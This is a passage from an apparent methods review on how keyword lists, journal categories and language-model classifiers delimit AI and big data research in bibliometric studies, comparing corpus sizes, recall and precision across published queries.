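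A query made of recent terms can make a field look newer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found 5,840 publications with an updated version of the 2015 query. The yearly number was low and nearly flat from 2000 to 2010, then climbed steeply after 2012. They credit the climb to the Obama administration's Big Data Research and Development Initiative, announced in 2012, and to funding from other governments. Such funding can pay for new research, but it also gives researchers a reason to describe their existing work as big data, and a count of papers that use the phrase cannot separate the two effects. The query also partly explains the flat years, since Google's MapReduce dates only from 2004 and the public hardly knew the phrase "big data" before the end of that decade.

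One alternative is to ask what a paper does with its data. Miyazaki and Ruiz-Navas studied how two public broadcasters, the BBC and Japan's NHK, were using big data. They picked out the broadcasters' papers that shared keywords with the big data literature, then checked the abstracts for at least one of the "three Vs" of a common definition: volume (a great deal of data), velocity (data that arrives fast or needs processing at once) and variety (data in mixed formats). A method for learning viewers' preferences would qualify if it analyzed live Twitter traffic about a new drama, but not if it analyzed a survey of 100 people.

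The BBC's project to index more than 70,000 radio programmes, about three years of continuous audio, qualified for its volume and variety, whatever the engineers called it. The test is generous, because a project needs only one of the Vs and almost anything involving live television has velocity. Someone also has to read every abstract. Miyazaki and Ruiz-Navas list the amount of human work as a limitation of their study, even though it covered only two organisations.

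In a technical review, the Japanese internet company IIJ (2015) suggested that "big data" was reaching the end of its shelf life as a buzzword, and cited the research firm Gartner, which had said in 2014 that it was moving towards the "Trough of Disillusionment". Scholars kept using the phrase. Chen, Qiu and Yu (2021), in *China's research contribution in big data*, searched two Web of Science journal indexes for it and found 22,666 papers from 2003 to April 2021. Huang and colleagues had found 2,444 up to the end of 2014, including conference papers, so roughly nine in ten of the later total must have appeared after 2014. These counts show that a phrase can go out of fashion in industry years before it becomes rare in journals, though they do not show whether the yearly number of papers had already peaked by 2021.

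### Where big data overlaps with AI

Many of those later papers could equally count as AI research. Huang and colleagues accepted "machine learning" and "support vector machine" as search terms for big data, under the size condition, but Liu and colleagues tested "big data" as a search term for AI and rejected it. Their core query found only 3,027 (18.7%) of the 16,201 articles that matched "big data", so they excluded the term without reading any of the other 13,174.

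This rejection is easier to defend than the rejection of "computer vision", because much big data research has little to do with AI. Chen and colleagues used citations to sort their papers into 33 clusters, including cloud computing, the Internet of Things, health information, and social issues such as privacy. Work on machine learning and deep learning is in the middle of their map, with applications around it.

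The term "artificial intelligence" is a poor guide to the overlap between AI and big data research. Zhang and colleagues were surprised by how seldom it occurred in the big data papers they studied, although "machine learning" was prominent and terms such as "neural network" were common. They attribute this to branches of AI having matured into research areas with their own names. Miyazaki and Ruiz-Navas counted keywords instead of papers, and found "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "speech recognition" among 642 keywords that mark knowledge flowing into big data.

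Adding AI terms to a big data query without a condition would return too many papers. Chen and colleagues searched for papers that lacked the phrase "big data" but contained one of eight related terms, including "machine learn*", "deep learn*" and "cloud comput*". They found 144,483, more than six times as many as the phrase had found. They narrowed these results by citations, rather than by the size expressions Huang and colleagues had used to narrow the legacy terms. They kept a paper if it cited at least five papers in their core set or was cited at least five times by papers in that set.

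467 papers met the first rule and 1,726 met the second. Chen and colleagues report a combined total of 1,650 after removing duplicates, but the total can't be lower than the 1,726 papers that met the second rule. The correct number is between 1,726 and 2,193, which is at most 1.5% of the candidates.

They also dropped 7,825 of the 22,666 papers that did use the phrase, because no chain of citations linked them to the main group. Some of these probably mention big data only in passing. Others may be serious work that cites only its own discipline, such as a legal scholar's paper on big data and privacy that refers only to statutes and law journals.

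Liu and colleagues' searches put at least 3,027 articles in both fields, so a funder who adds a count of AI papers to a count of big data papers will include those articles twice. The overlap also affects trends, because a researcher who wrote "big data" in an abstract in 2014 and "deep learning" in 2019, for much the same kind of project, would appear to have left one field and entered the other.

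## Which papers does a keyword search miss, and what do they have in common?

Authors often don't name their field because they expect their readers to know it. A researcher presenting a proof at a machine-learning conference has no need to mention that machine learning is part of AI. A lawyer writing about an automated benefits decision may not think of the subject as AI at all. The papers that a keyword search misses therefore tend to come from particular disciplines, periods, languages and kinds of publication. This can distort comparisons between groups, because the search misses a larger share of some groups than of others.

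### Papers that name a method but not the field

An ecologist might map bird habitats with a random forest, a technique that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The paper's abstract will probably contain "random forest" and perhaps no other AI term. Sjögårde reviewed earlier bibliometric studies of AI and found several that had searched only for "artificial intelligence", which misses papers like the ecologist's. Three of his four examples covered health care, agriculture and wastewater treatment, where authors may be especially likely to name the technique without mentioning AI.

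A keyword search can miss many relevant papers. Liu and colleagues found 14,190 journal articles from 2010 to March 2020 that contain "random forest", but only 6,594 of them also contain one of their ten core terms, such as "machine learning". They read 25 abstracts from the other 7,596 and judged 23 to be about AI. If that sample is typical, a search using only the core terms misses about 7,000 relevant articles on this one method. The longer query finds them because it includes "random forest", but an analyst has to think of every such method in advance.

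A longer list of search terms still misses papers that don't name their AI method in the abstract. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used a language model to look for AI methods in the abstracts and methods sections of 347,522 articles from *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers all the sciences. The model found them in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the methods sections.

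| Domain | AI methods found in abstract | AI methods found in full text | Abstract figure as a share of full-text figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% | 29% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% | 23% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% | 21% |

Castro-Torres and colleagues used a language model here instead of keywords, but a keyword search of the same abstracts has no more text to work with. The true gap may be smaller than the table shows, because they did not check the full-text results for false positives. *PLOS ONE* also favours quantitative work, so the full-text percentages are probably too high for science as a whole. Some of the extra papers may use AI for only one small step, and an analyst might not want to count those papers.

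### Theory papers with no field word in the title

Schoeberl and colleagues collected papers from 13 leading conferences on AI and related subjects, and listed five that their classifier had wrongly rejected:

- "Differentially Private Data Release for Data Mining" (KDD, a data-mining conference, 2011)
- "Traveling the Silk Road: a Measurement Analysis of a Large Anonymous Online Marketplace" (the World Wide Web conference, 2013)
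- "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference" (AAAI, a general AI conference, 2014)
- "Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications" (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2017)
- "Optimal Algorithms for Non-Smooth Distributed Optimization in Networks" (NIPS, now NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, 2018)

None of these titles contains any of the 104 English search terms that Schoeberl and colleagues used or the 99 that Liu and colleagues used. A keyword search could still find the papers through their abstracts, but the 104 terms found only half of the papers from the 13 conferences, so thousands of abstracts must also lack a listed term.

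Most of the five titles use mathematical and statistical terms. "Greedy maximization", for example, means building a set by repeatedly adding the item that helps most at that moment. Machine-learning researchers use it for tasks such as choosing which measurements to give a model, but the paper's contribution is a theorem about functions, and the title describes that theorem. The title could omit the application because everyone at the conference knew it. The full names of ICML and KDD contain the listed terms "machine learning" and "knowledge discovery", but the search covered only titles and abstracts.

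The Silk Road paper measures trade on an online black market, which few people would call AI research. The classifier was arguably right to reject this one, and its presence on the list shows that a conference programme is an imperfect benchmark.

### Social research about "algorithms"

Many social scientists and lawyers who study the effects of AI write about "algorithms", "automated decision-making" or "datafication", the conversion of people's lives into data that organisations can analyse. Henman (2022), a chief investigator at an Australian research centre for automated decision-making and society, wrote about digital technology in government in *Digital Social Policy*. Neither the article's title nor the centre's name contains a term from either list. In *Studying algorithms in social sciences*, Ambrosio and De Falco (2025) found enough work under the word "algorithm" for a bibliometric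 review, and enough from 2024 alone for a closer reading.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviews algorithm audits, which are studies that test whether systems such as search engines treat people unfairly. It searched for "algorithmic bias", "algorithmic discrimination", "algorithmic fairness" and "algorithmic accountability". None of these phrases is on the list from Liu and colleagues or the one from Schoeberl and colleagues. An audit would enter either corpus only if it also used a listed term such as "machine learning" or, for Liu and colleagues, if their subject category covered the journal.

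Even the four specialist phrases missed some papers, so the reviewers also collected papers that cited any of three well-known works on studying algorithms. Many of these dated from 2015 or earlier, so researchers were evidently auditing algorithms before the current phrases became standard.

Nobody seems to have measured how many papers of this kind an AI query misses. The closest figure is the 21% for the social sciences and humanities in the table above, the lowest of the four domains. But it covers social scientists who use AI as a method, not those who study how AI affects people.

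However, Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that in the social sciences and humanities, searching abstracts for 60 AI terms returned more papers than their language model identified as using AI methods. They think the extra papers discuss AI without using it. So a keyword search finds social research on AI when the abstract contains the technical terms. If one sociologist interviews welfare officers about "machine learning" and another interviews them about "the algorithm", the search will find only the first study, although both may be about the same software.

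Adding the word "algorithm" to the query would bring in far too many irrelevant papers, since researchers in every branch of computing use it. Schoeberl and colleagues give it as an example of a term too general to be useful. Adding the four audit phrases would probably reduce precision much less. A broad term can also work if the query requires a second word from a narrow subject. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) Combined broad terms such as "algorithm", "computation", "data-driven" and "resource allocation" with words such as "homeless" and "unhoused".

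Whether all such papers belong in an AI corpus depends on what the corpus is for. The homelessness review covers computer systems that apply programmed rules to make decisions about people, and some of these may be simple scoring formulas with no learning. Papers about such formulas add little to a measure of technical progress, but a study of automated public services should probably include them, because a family refused housing has much the same complaint whether a formula or a neural network made the decision.

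Choices made before the search can remove social research too. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) studied how AI has spread through 20 fields, and wanted to include critical discussion of AI as well as technical work. They left out law, sociology and geography because their database, Semantic Scholar, covered those fields unevenly from year to year. They also built their keyword list from technical papers on arXiv. They started with a few obvious terms, used a program to find the ten words closest in meaning to each, and asked AI experts to correct the results. This is a sensible way to find the terms engineers use, but it is unlikely to find social research terms such as "datafication".

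### Vocabulary drift

The words researchers use for their work change over time, so a list of search terms works best for papers from around the time it was made. Dunham and colleagues tested this with 100 terms they had chosen in early 2019. Measured against arXiv's subject tags, the list had an F1 score of 0.61 for papers from 2019, and the score fell steadily going back to 2010.

Dunham and colleagues take the decline as a sign of a fast-moving field, but part of it may be because AI papers were much rarer on arXiv in 2010. Precision drops when relevant papers are rare, even if the search terms work equally well. Suppose a search finds half of all AI papers and wrongly matches 2% of the others. In a database of 1,000 papers, 200 of them on AI, it returns 100 relevant papers and 16 irrelevant ones, a precision of 86%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are on AI, it returns 10 relevant papers and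 about 20 irrelevant ones, a precision of about a third. Recall is 50% in both cases, so recall for each year would have been a better test of drift, but Dunham and colleagues give only the F1 scores.

The clearest examples of drift are terms that became common after the lists were finished. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Schoeberl and colleagues included "large language model", "transformer" or "generative AI". Schoeberl and colleagues drew up their list in 2019 and 2020 and published it in July 2023, more than half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Neither list will match an abstract in which doctors test how well ChatGPT answers patients' questions and describe it only as a "large language model".

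Some of the new terms, such as "large language model", are distinctive and so easy to add. "Transformer" is harder because it can mean either the neural-network design behind most language models or an electrical device that changes voltage. Searching for the word alone would add many papers on power grids to the corpus, so it would need a condition, like the one Huang and colleagues used for the older big data terms.

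Researchers' topics change along with their words. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) studied six years of papers from EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and found a shift from the field's classic tasks towards reasoning and multimodality, the combination of text with images or sound. They argue that keyword counts blur this shift because abstracts mention background and motivation as well as new results. A paper on reasoning may still mention machine translation in its first sentence, and a keyword search counts that mention like any other. They therefore had a language model extract only the contributions each paper claimed, and then grouped those.

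A list of recent terms, by contrast, misses older work. Until the 1980s, most AI researchers worked in the rule-based tradition known as symbolic AI. Duede and colleagues call its vocabulary "highly distinct" from that of neural networks, and they deliberately chose terms for AI as people understand it today. They started their count in 1985, around when they say the field shifted away from symbolic methods.

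With this list, they found that the percentage of papers engaging with AI grew by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022. That figure probably overstates the growth of AI research as a whole. Research on symbolic AI continued after 1985, and a 1987 paper on a rule-based program for diagnosing infections might match only if it also used "artificial intelligence" or another general term. Each early paper that the list misses lowers the starting point and makes the later growth look larger.

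Analysts also drop older terms to keep out irrelevant papers. Sjögårde searched with Medical Subject Headings, the US National Library of Medicine's controlled vocabulary for biomedical papers. The library places "Expert Systems", "Fuzzy Logic", "Knowledge Bases" and "Robotics" under "Artificial Intelligence", but Sjögårde left out all four because he considered them not specific enough to AI. This probably did little harm in his search, which covered papers from 2016 onward, but the same choice in a history of medical AI would remove much of the early work.

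Beckert and Kroll tried to cover both periods. They compared eight bibliometric studies, interviewed 18 experts and examined textbooks and degree programmes, and concluded that no existing list covered the whole field. Their own list has 19 main entries and 72 subentries, including symbolic AI, machine learning and applications such as facial recognition. They argue that the current dominance of language models should not hide the contribution of older branches. But a list this broad can also match papers that aren't about AI. One of its application areas is "automation", a word that factory engineers have used for decades without meaning AI.

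### Papers in other languages

Schoeberl and colleagues searched with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. They developed each list separately, starting from a few terms such as "machine learning", finding words that appeared alongside them, and keeping those that occurred mostly in relevant papers.

The Chinese list covers fewer topics than its 35 terms suggest, because four of them are different ways to write "face recognition" and two are translations of "deep learning". It has no terms for recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles or image classification, which the English list includes. The search would therefore find a Chinese paper on recommending films only if the paper matched another term or had an English abstract that matched. The shorter list doesn't necessarily have lower recall, since a few common terms may find most of the papers. Schoeberl and colleagues did not test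 how well the Chinese search worked, and they advise checking its results by hand.

The search terms were only in English and Chinese. A Korean or Spanish paper could match only if its record also contained text in one of those languages. Many journals print English abstracts, so the loss is probably greatest in research written for a national audience, such as work on law, education and public policy.

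Duede and colleagues removed all abstracts that were not in English, about 17 million of 101 million (17%). They lost far more papers because more than half of the roughly 214 million records in their database had no abstract. They searched only abstracts, so they could not classify any of those papers, even one with "neural network" in its title.

Castro-Torres and colleagues instead translated their search terms automatically. This takes little effort and treats every language the same way, but a literal translation may not be the phrase that local researchers use. Even one technical term can have several equivalents, as with the four Chinese versions of "face recognition".

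### Conference papers and books

Some papers match the search terms but are left out because they are the wrong type of document. Liu and colleagues counted only journal articles, not conference papers. In most sciences this makes little difference, because a conference paper is often an early version of an article. But computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences and may never turn it into an article.

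The best-known example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Its abstract mentions neural networks, so it matches one of the ten core terms. But Liu and colleagues' corpus cannot contain it, because the corpus includes only journal articles and the paper was published at NeurIPS, a conference. Adding search terms would not bring in this paper or any of the five that Schoeberl and colleagues listed. The 13 conferences in Schoeberl and colleagues' study produced 88,305 papers from 2010 onwards, and a corpus of journal articles leaves out all of them.

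Excluding conference papers affects some AI researchers more than others. Someone who develops new methods for computer vision is likely to publish at a conference, while a radiologist who applies those methods to scans will publish in a medical journal. The exclusion therefore makes AI research look more applied than it is. Adding conference papers can require a different database, since about 82% of the Web of Science papers from 2010 to 2019 were from journals, according to Dunham and colleagues.

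Keyword searches can also miss books, where scholars in the humanities and law often publish their main arguments. Castro-Torres and colleagues included books and book chapters only if the database held at least 200 characters of their abstract. Many scholarly books have no abstract, so this rule may well have removed more work from history and philosophy than from chemistry.

### When "AI" means something else

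Keyword searches also return irrelevant papers, and the abbreviation "AI" is the most familiar cause. Liu and colleagues found 164 meanings for it in a dictionary of abbreviations, 50 of them in science and medicine. Besides artificial insemination, it can stand for avian influenza, adequate intake (in nutrition), aridity index (in climate research) and aromatase inhibitor (a type of breast cancer drug). These errors, too, are concentrated in particular fields, so including "AI" in a query would greatly overstate the amount of artificial intelligence research in veterinary science and agriculture.

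Leaving out the abbreviation "AI" was an easy decision in 2020, but it now causes searches to miss more papers. The existing lists match "generative artificial intelligence" but not "generative AI". They also miss "AI ethics" and "AI governance", which are common phrases in social research. Analysts can recover most of these papers by adding these phrases, which are rarely ambiguous, to the lists. They can also combine "AI" with a narrow subject, as the homelessness reviewers did, because a paper about homeless people is unlikely to concern artificial insemination.

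Other abbreviations cause the same problem. Duede and colleagues left out "ML", for machine learning, because it also means millilitre. Language models make related mistakes. The one that Castro-Torres and colleagues used sometimes mistook "autoinducer" (a signalling chemical in bacteria), "artificial limb" and "artificial noise" for AI terms.

### How unequal recall changes the results

The effect of these omissions on a comparison can be worked out exactly. Suppose that a group, such as a country or a discipline, wrote a share s of all the papers in a field, and that the search finds a fraction r of the group's papers. Its share of the corpus will be:

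Observed share = (s × r) ÷ (the sum of s × r over all groups)

If r is the same for every group, it cancels out and the observed shares are correct. For example, a search that finds only 30% of a field still gives accurate shares if it finds 30% of every group's papers.

Suppose two groups each wrote half of the papers, and the search finds 80% of the first group's papers and 40% of the second's. The first group's observed share is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, and the second group's is 33%. An analyst who saw only the corpus would conclude that the first group published twice as much as the second. If the second group had instead written 10% of the papers, its observed share would be 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%.

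The formula assumes that every paper in the corpus is relevant. If precision also differs between groups, each r has to be divided by that group's precision, because irrelevant papers inflate the count. A group with low recall and low precision can end up with about the right share by accident, even though many of its counted papers are irrelevant.

The *PLOS ONE* results show the same distortion in real data. AI methods were about 2.5 times as common in the social sciences and humanities as in medicine when measured in full texts (11.2% against 4.5%), but only 1.6 times as common when measured in abstracts (2.4% against 1.5%). The life sciences had a much higher rate than medicine in the full texts, at 7.1%, but almost the same rate in the abstracts.

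The groups can also be periods of time. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 5.6% of full texts up to 2019 and 12.4% from 2020 to 2024, slightly more than double. In abstracts, the share more than quadrupled, from 1.1% to 4.6%. Authors who used AI had become more likely to mention it in the abstract, perhaps because they had settled on standard ways to report it. Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected the opposite, since AI was becoming routine. Both measures show growth, as they say, but if the full-text figures are right, anyone relying on abstracts would have got nearly twice the true rate of increase.

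An analyst who knows each group's recall can correct the shares by dividing each group's count by its recall and recalculating the percentages. In the example with two equal groups, 67 ÷ 0.8 and 33 ÷ 0.4 are both about 83, which restores the even split. But measuring recall requires a benchmark set for each group. The subject tags on arXiv papers provide one for computer scientists, but arXiv has few papers by lawyers or sociologists, so the correction is hardest to make for some of the groups that probably need it most.

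## How much do results differ between keyword lists applied to the same database?

Liu and colleagues ran four AI search queries, their own and three earlier ones, on journal articles from 2010 to 28 May 2020 in two Web of Science indexes. The largest total was forty times the smallest. Running the queries on the same records isolates the effect of the search terms, whereas counts from separate studies can also differ because they used different databases, years or document types.

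### Four lists, one set of articles

| List | Articles found | Share of Gao's articles found | Share of Zhou's articles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 13,310 | 100% | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 57,993 | Under a third | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 337,174 | 100% | Just over 78% |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 532,314 | 100% | 76% |

Gao and colleagues searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The two largest corpora contain all the articles that search returned, because both keyword lists include the phrase. But only 4% of the articles that Liu and colleagues count as AI research have the phrase in their records, so almost all of that corpus depends on the choice of other terms.

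Zhou and colleagues started from 374 publications with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. They picked out 23 core papers, took keywords from them and added more with the help of experts. The resulting query found four times as many articles as Gao's query but missed more than two-thirds of the articles that Gao's found. According to Liu and colleagues, it misses articles that use "artificial intelligence" elsewhere in the record, such as the abstract.

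About 22% of Zhou's articles, or nearly 13,000, are missing from Liu's much larger corpus. Liu and colleagues do not say what these articles are about. Some may concern artificial insemination or avian influenza, if the expanded query still searched titles for "AI".

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, built its list for a report on AI inventions and research (WIPO, 2019). About 244,000 articles are in both its corpus and Liu's, which is 46% of WIPO's corpus and 72% of Liu's. Another 93,000 or so are only in Liu's corpus, and 288,000 are only in WIPO's. The shared articles make up 39% of the roughly 625,000 that at least one of the two lists finds.

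### What three terms did to the total

WIPO's total of 532,314 is about 58% larger than Liu and colleagues' total of 337,174. They write that it is 37% larger, probably because they divided the difference by WIPO's total instead of their own.

The results from WIPO's keyword list and from Liu and colleagues' list differ by 195,140 articles. When Liu and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that three terms on WIPO's list but not theirs, "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic", returned 195,477 records. The largest groups of these records were in public health and medicine, where a manual check found very few papers related to AI. Only about 4% were in computer science.

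"Logistic regression" accounts for about nine-tenths of these records. Medical researchers routinely use the technique to estimate how age, smoking and other factors affect the chance of a disease. The other two terms, which both have a long history in AI, together found only about 19,000 articles. Dropping "logistic regression" alone would have removed most of the irrelevant papers, so the criticism of WIPO's list applies mainly to that term.

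The two lists differ more than the close match between 195,140 and 195,477 suggests. Without the three terms, WIPO's total could fall to about 337,000, almost exactly Liu's. Yet more than 90,000 articles in each corpus, over a quarter of its total, would still be missing from the other.

Liu and colleagues also report that their own query finds only 5,334 of the 195,477 records, which looks too low. In their table of rejected terms, the ten core terms alone match 3,620 of the articles found by "logistic regression", 2,762 of those found by "fuzzy logic" and 1,008 of those found by "hidden Markov model". These total 7,390, and few articles are likely to be counted more than once. Either way, the query leaves out the great majority of the 195,477 records.

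### Was the comparison fair to WIPO?

WIPO wrote its list for Scopus. About 60 words and phrases applied to all subjects, and about 35 others applied only to mathematics, computer science and engineering. Web of Science uses different subject categories, so anyone who uses the list there has to translate these limits or drop them. Liu and colleagues describe the limits but do not say whether they translated or dropped them.

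Liu and colleagues' results show that they searched for "logistic regression" without restriction, because most of the articles it found were in medicine, which a restriction would have prevented. This was fair if the term was among WIPO's 60 unrestricted ones. If WIPO had restricted it, Liu and colleagues removed the safeguard meant to keep out medical statistics and caused much of the excess themselves. They do not say which group the term belonged to, so the total of 532,314 may overstate what WIPO's method would find. Even without the WIPO total, the largest total is 25 times the smallest.

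WIPO itself found more than 1.6 million scientific publications on AI since the 1950s, according to vLex's *WIPO Technology Trends 2019*, a summary of the report. This total does not settle the question, because it comes from a different database and covers several more decades.

The comparison also mixes keywords with journal categories, because Liu's query includes the Web of Science category for artificial intelligence. Some of the 93,000 articles that only Liu's query found probably matched that category rather than better-chosen keywords.

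Liu and colleagues conclude that their query appropriately balances recall and precision, but they did not estimate either measure for any of the four corpora as a whole. They did show that a large part of WIPO's corpus is off topic. Their query's total falls between two extremes, but that is not evidence that the query is accurate.

### Longer lists are not always broader

Beckert and Kroll compared published lists by reading them rather than running them as searches. They began with the list in the OECD's *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020). The OECD's analysts used text mining on scientific papers, patents and software from the code-sharing site GitHub to arrive at 168 terms, from "action recognition" to "xgboost". Expert reviewers marked 39 of these as "somewhat general", including "robot", "image processing" and "text mining". Beckert and Kroll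 found the list broad and partly unspecific even without those 39. In 2023 the OECD sorted the terms under eleven headings without changing them.

Schoeberl and colleagues used the English list from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has 104 terms. Liu's list has 99, but the two differ a great deal. Liu and colleagues had tested and rejected at least 17 of the terms on CSET's list, including "computer vision", "speech recognition", "pattern recognition", "feature extraction" and "knowledge representation". CSET's analysts also keep changing their list. Beckert and Kroll counted eight additions and five deletions between the 2022 and 2023 versions.

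In 2022, Gao and Ding (unconnected to the four-list comparison above) published a list of 20 terms extracted from papers and patents to show what AI research was about between 2015 and 2019. As a search query, the list would be broad despite its length, because it includes "classification", "prediction", "data mining" and "big data". Biologists classify species and economists predict inflation without using AI. Two other terms, "artificial neural network" and "deep neural network", would add no results because "neural network" already finds every paper that contains them.

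The number of terms is therefore a poor guide to the size of the corpus. Beckert and Kroll note that analysts who follow similar procedures can produce very different lists, because small changes in a threshold or in the starting papers affect the result.

### How Fraunhofer ISI built its own list

Beckert and Kroll built their own list because older lists underrepresented or omitted language models and newer ones covered little else. They took terms from the studies they had reviewed and from their interviews with experts, then ran trial searches. They removed terms that found very few papers. If a term found too many irrelevant papers, they paired it with a second term, as in "fuzzy logic AND AI" or "automation AND AI". Finally, they compared the results with parts of other studies to check that they were plausible. The final list, dated September 2024, has 19 main entries and 72 subordinate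 ones.

The added conditions improve precision, but many do so by making their entries redundant. "Artificial intelligence" is a main entry, so a search that joins the entries with OR already returns every paper that matches "pattern recognition AND artificial intelligence". The same applies to entries that require "machine learning" or "deep learning", which are also main entries. At least 15 entries add no papers for this reason. They are still useful for dividing a corpus into topics, but a paper on pattern recognition that never uses the term "artificial intelligence" is excluded unless it matches another entry.

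Entries that require the abbreviation "AI" can add papers, some of which may not be about artificial intelligence. For example, "Uncertainty AND AI" would match a nutrition paper on uncertainty in the adequate intake (AI) of a vitamin.

### Five million papers in Scopus

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* reports a much larger count. In March 2025, its 203 keywords found 5,193,154 papers in Scopus from 2000 to 2024, with the yearly number rising from about 40,000 to more than 600,000. Bianchini and his co-authors built the list by combining the terms from several earlier studies into 364 candidates and removing those they considered too generic.

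This total is 15 times as large as Liu's, but much of the gap does not come from the keyword list, since counts also differ widely for single terms that both studies included. "Support vector machine" matched 34,278 articles in Liu and colleagues' study and 228,455 papers in Scopus, nearly seven times as many. For "computer vision" the numbers were 11,386 and 249,048, a factor of 22. The Scopus search covered 15 more years and included the conference papers that Liu and colleagues had left out.

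Bianchini and his co-authors also tried three shorter lists on the same papers, which does isolate the effect of the terms:

| Terms | Share of the full corpus | Approximate number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 203 | 100% | 5,193,000 |
| Ten of the most frequent | 62.1% | 3,225,000 |
| Six of those ten, without the broadest | 45.3% | 2,352,000 |
| Twenty "core AI" terms | 44.2% | 2,295,000 |

The twenty-term list found fewer papers than the six-term list, mostly because it leaves out "computer vision" and "learning algorithm". Adding "image processing", "feature extraction", "genetic algorithm" and "pattern recognition" to the six-term list, for ten terms in total, brought in almost 900,000 more papers.

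More than half of the full corpus matches none of the twenty core terms. Some of these papers, such as those on speech recognition, are clearly AI research. But the 203 terms also include "virtual reality" (192,361 papers), "objective function" (113,739) and "unmanned aerial vehicle" (107,212). An objective function is the quantity a calculation is meant to maximise or minimise, and engineers used the phrase long before they used machine learning. The 5.19 million papers are better described as covering AI and neighbouring areas of computing.

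The researchers tested the 203 terms on about 121,500 papers whose authors had thanked a supercomputing facility. They compared the keyword results with a language model's classifications of the full texts. Taking the model's classifications as correct, the keywords had a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 62.1%. Even this broad list identified fewer AI papers than the model did, 10,946 against 14,004. Precision may well be lower in the whole corpus, which probably contains more papers on subjects like virtual reality.

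Their findings on new ideas held with every list and changed much less than the totals. The coefficient linking AI to new terms that other researchers later adopted was 0.18 with the full list and between 0.15 and 0.17 with the shorter ones. The coefficient for their most important result, an extra benefit from combining AI with supercomputing, fell from 0.28 to 0.21 with the twenty core terms and was then significant only at the 10% level. So a relationship between variables can hold even when a change of list cuts the size of the field by more than half.

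### Lists that cover language models

The list of 203 terms was assembled from earlier studies, so it lacks "large language model", even though the search ran more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The Fraunhofer ISI list includes "large language models", "generative AI", "foundation models" and "chatbot*", which makes it the most up to date of the general lists compared here.

Lists from 2026 go further, but each has a narrower purpose. *When AI Classifies* (2026) searched Web of Science for AI papers in public administration journals. Its terms include "generative AI", "agentic AI" and "AI agent" for all years since 1980, but "large language model", "LLM" and "GPT" only from 2023. The date limit is probably meant to exclude older meanings, since an LLM is also a law degree, but it also excludes a 2021 paper on GPT-3 that uses none of the other terms. Because the phrases are in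 quotation marks without wildcards, the search would also miss the plurals "large language models" and "LLMs".

Another approach is to search for the names of language models. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that help with literature reviews, used a Scopus query with dozens of these names, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, Falcon, Bloom and PaLM. This can find papers that mention only the name of the product they tested, but names that are ordinary words can match unrelated papers. The query also required a phrase such as "systematic review", which removes most of those papers but not, for example, a systematic review of palm oil and heart disease. The list needs a new entry whenever a company releases a model under a new name.

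Some analysts search with a broad list of terms and remove the irrelevant papers afterwards. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for seven broad terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "language model". GPT-4o then screened each abstract and kept only papers that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. People checked 50 of its decisions.

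For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Elsevier combined a broad search with a filter. Its analysts searched Scopus for about 800 terms, each scored as core, medium or low. A classifier then filtered the results based on how many terms of each kind a paper matched and whether Scopus had filed it under computer science. It could therefore reject a medical paper that matched only one low-scored term but accept a paper that matched the same term along with several core ones.

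## How can a field be delimited without relying on keywords?

Elsevier's classifier filtered the results of a keyword search, but an analyst can also start without a list of terms and select papers by the journal that published them, the works they cite or their resemblance to papers already labelled. Few of these methods avoid words altogether, because someone still has to find the first papers, name the groups of papers or describe the field to a model.

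### Journal lists and subject categories

The simplest alternative is to pick a set of journals or conferences and count everything in them. The analyst relies on the editors and reviewers who accepted the papers instead of reading them. But lists of journals can differ as much as lists of keywords. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) mentions one study of AI research that used 127 journals, another that used two conferences and a third that used a single journal.

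When many disciplines share a field, a short list of journals misses most of the papers. In 2007, Leydesdorff and Zhou used citations between journals to pick ten core journals for nanotechnology. Those journals published 9,027 articles in 2006. A search of the Science Citation Index Expanded for words beginning with "nano" found 39,889 articles from that year, and the broadest of several longer queries found 86,751.

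A field can be delimited by using a database's subject category as a list of journals. According to *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez, 2019), Web of Science and Scopus assign journals to categories by their titles, their scope and the citations between them. Web of Science's category for nanoscience and nanotechnology had 88 active journals. Scopus had no such category, so its users could not delimit the field this way.

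Muñoz-Écija and colleagues removed multidisciplinary journals from their own list of nanoscience journals, since a journal that covers every field cannot belong to just one. This makes sense for a list of journals, but it excludes every nanoscience paper in *Nature* or *Science*. Selecting papers by journal category would also miss much AI research. More than half of the articles Liu and colleagues found were in journals outside Web of Science's AI category.

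Some databases assign subjects to individual papers, as the US National Library of Medicine does with the headings that Sjögårde used. Zitt (2014), in *Meso-level retrieval*, considers such schemes among the best available, but notes that most specialised databases lack citation data and complete author addresses. An analyst could find the papers there but not reliably count them by country.

Subject categories also change slowly, and they reflect negotiation between scientists and librarians as well as the content of the papers. Zitt and colleagues write that studies comparing Web of Science's categories with citation data have usually found only modest agreement.

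### Following citations from a seed

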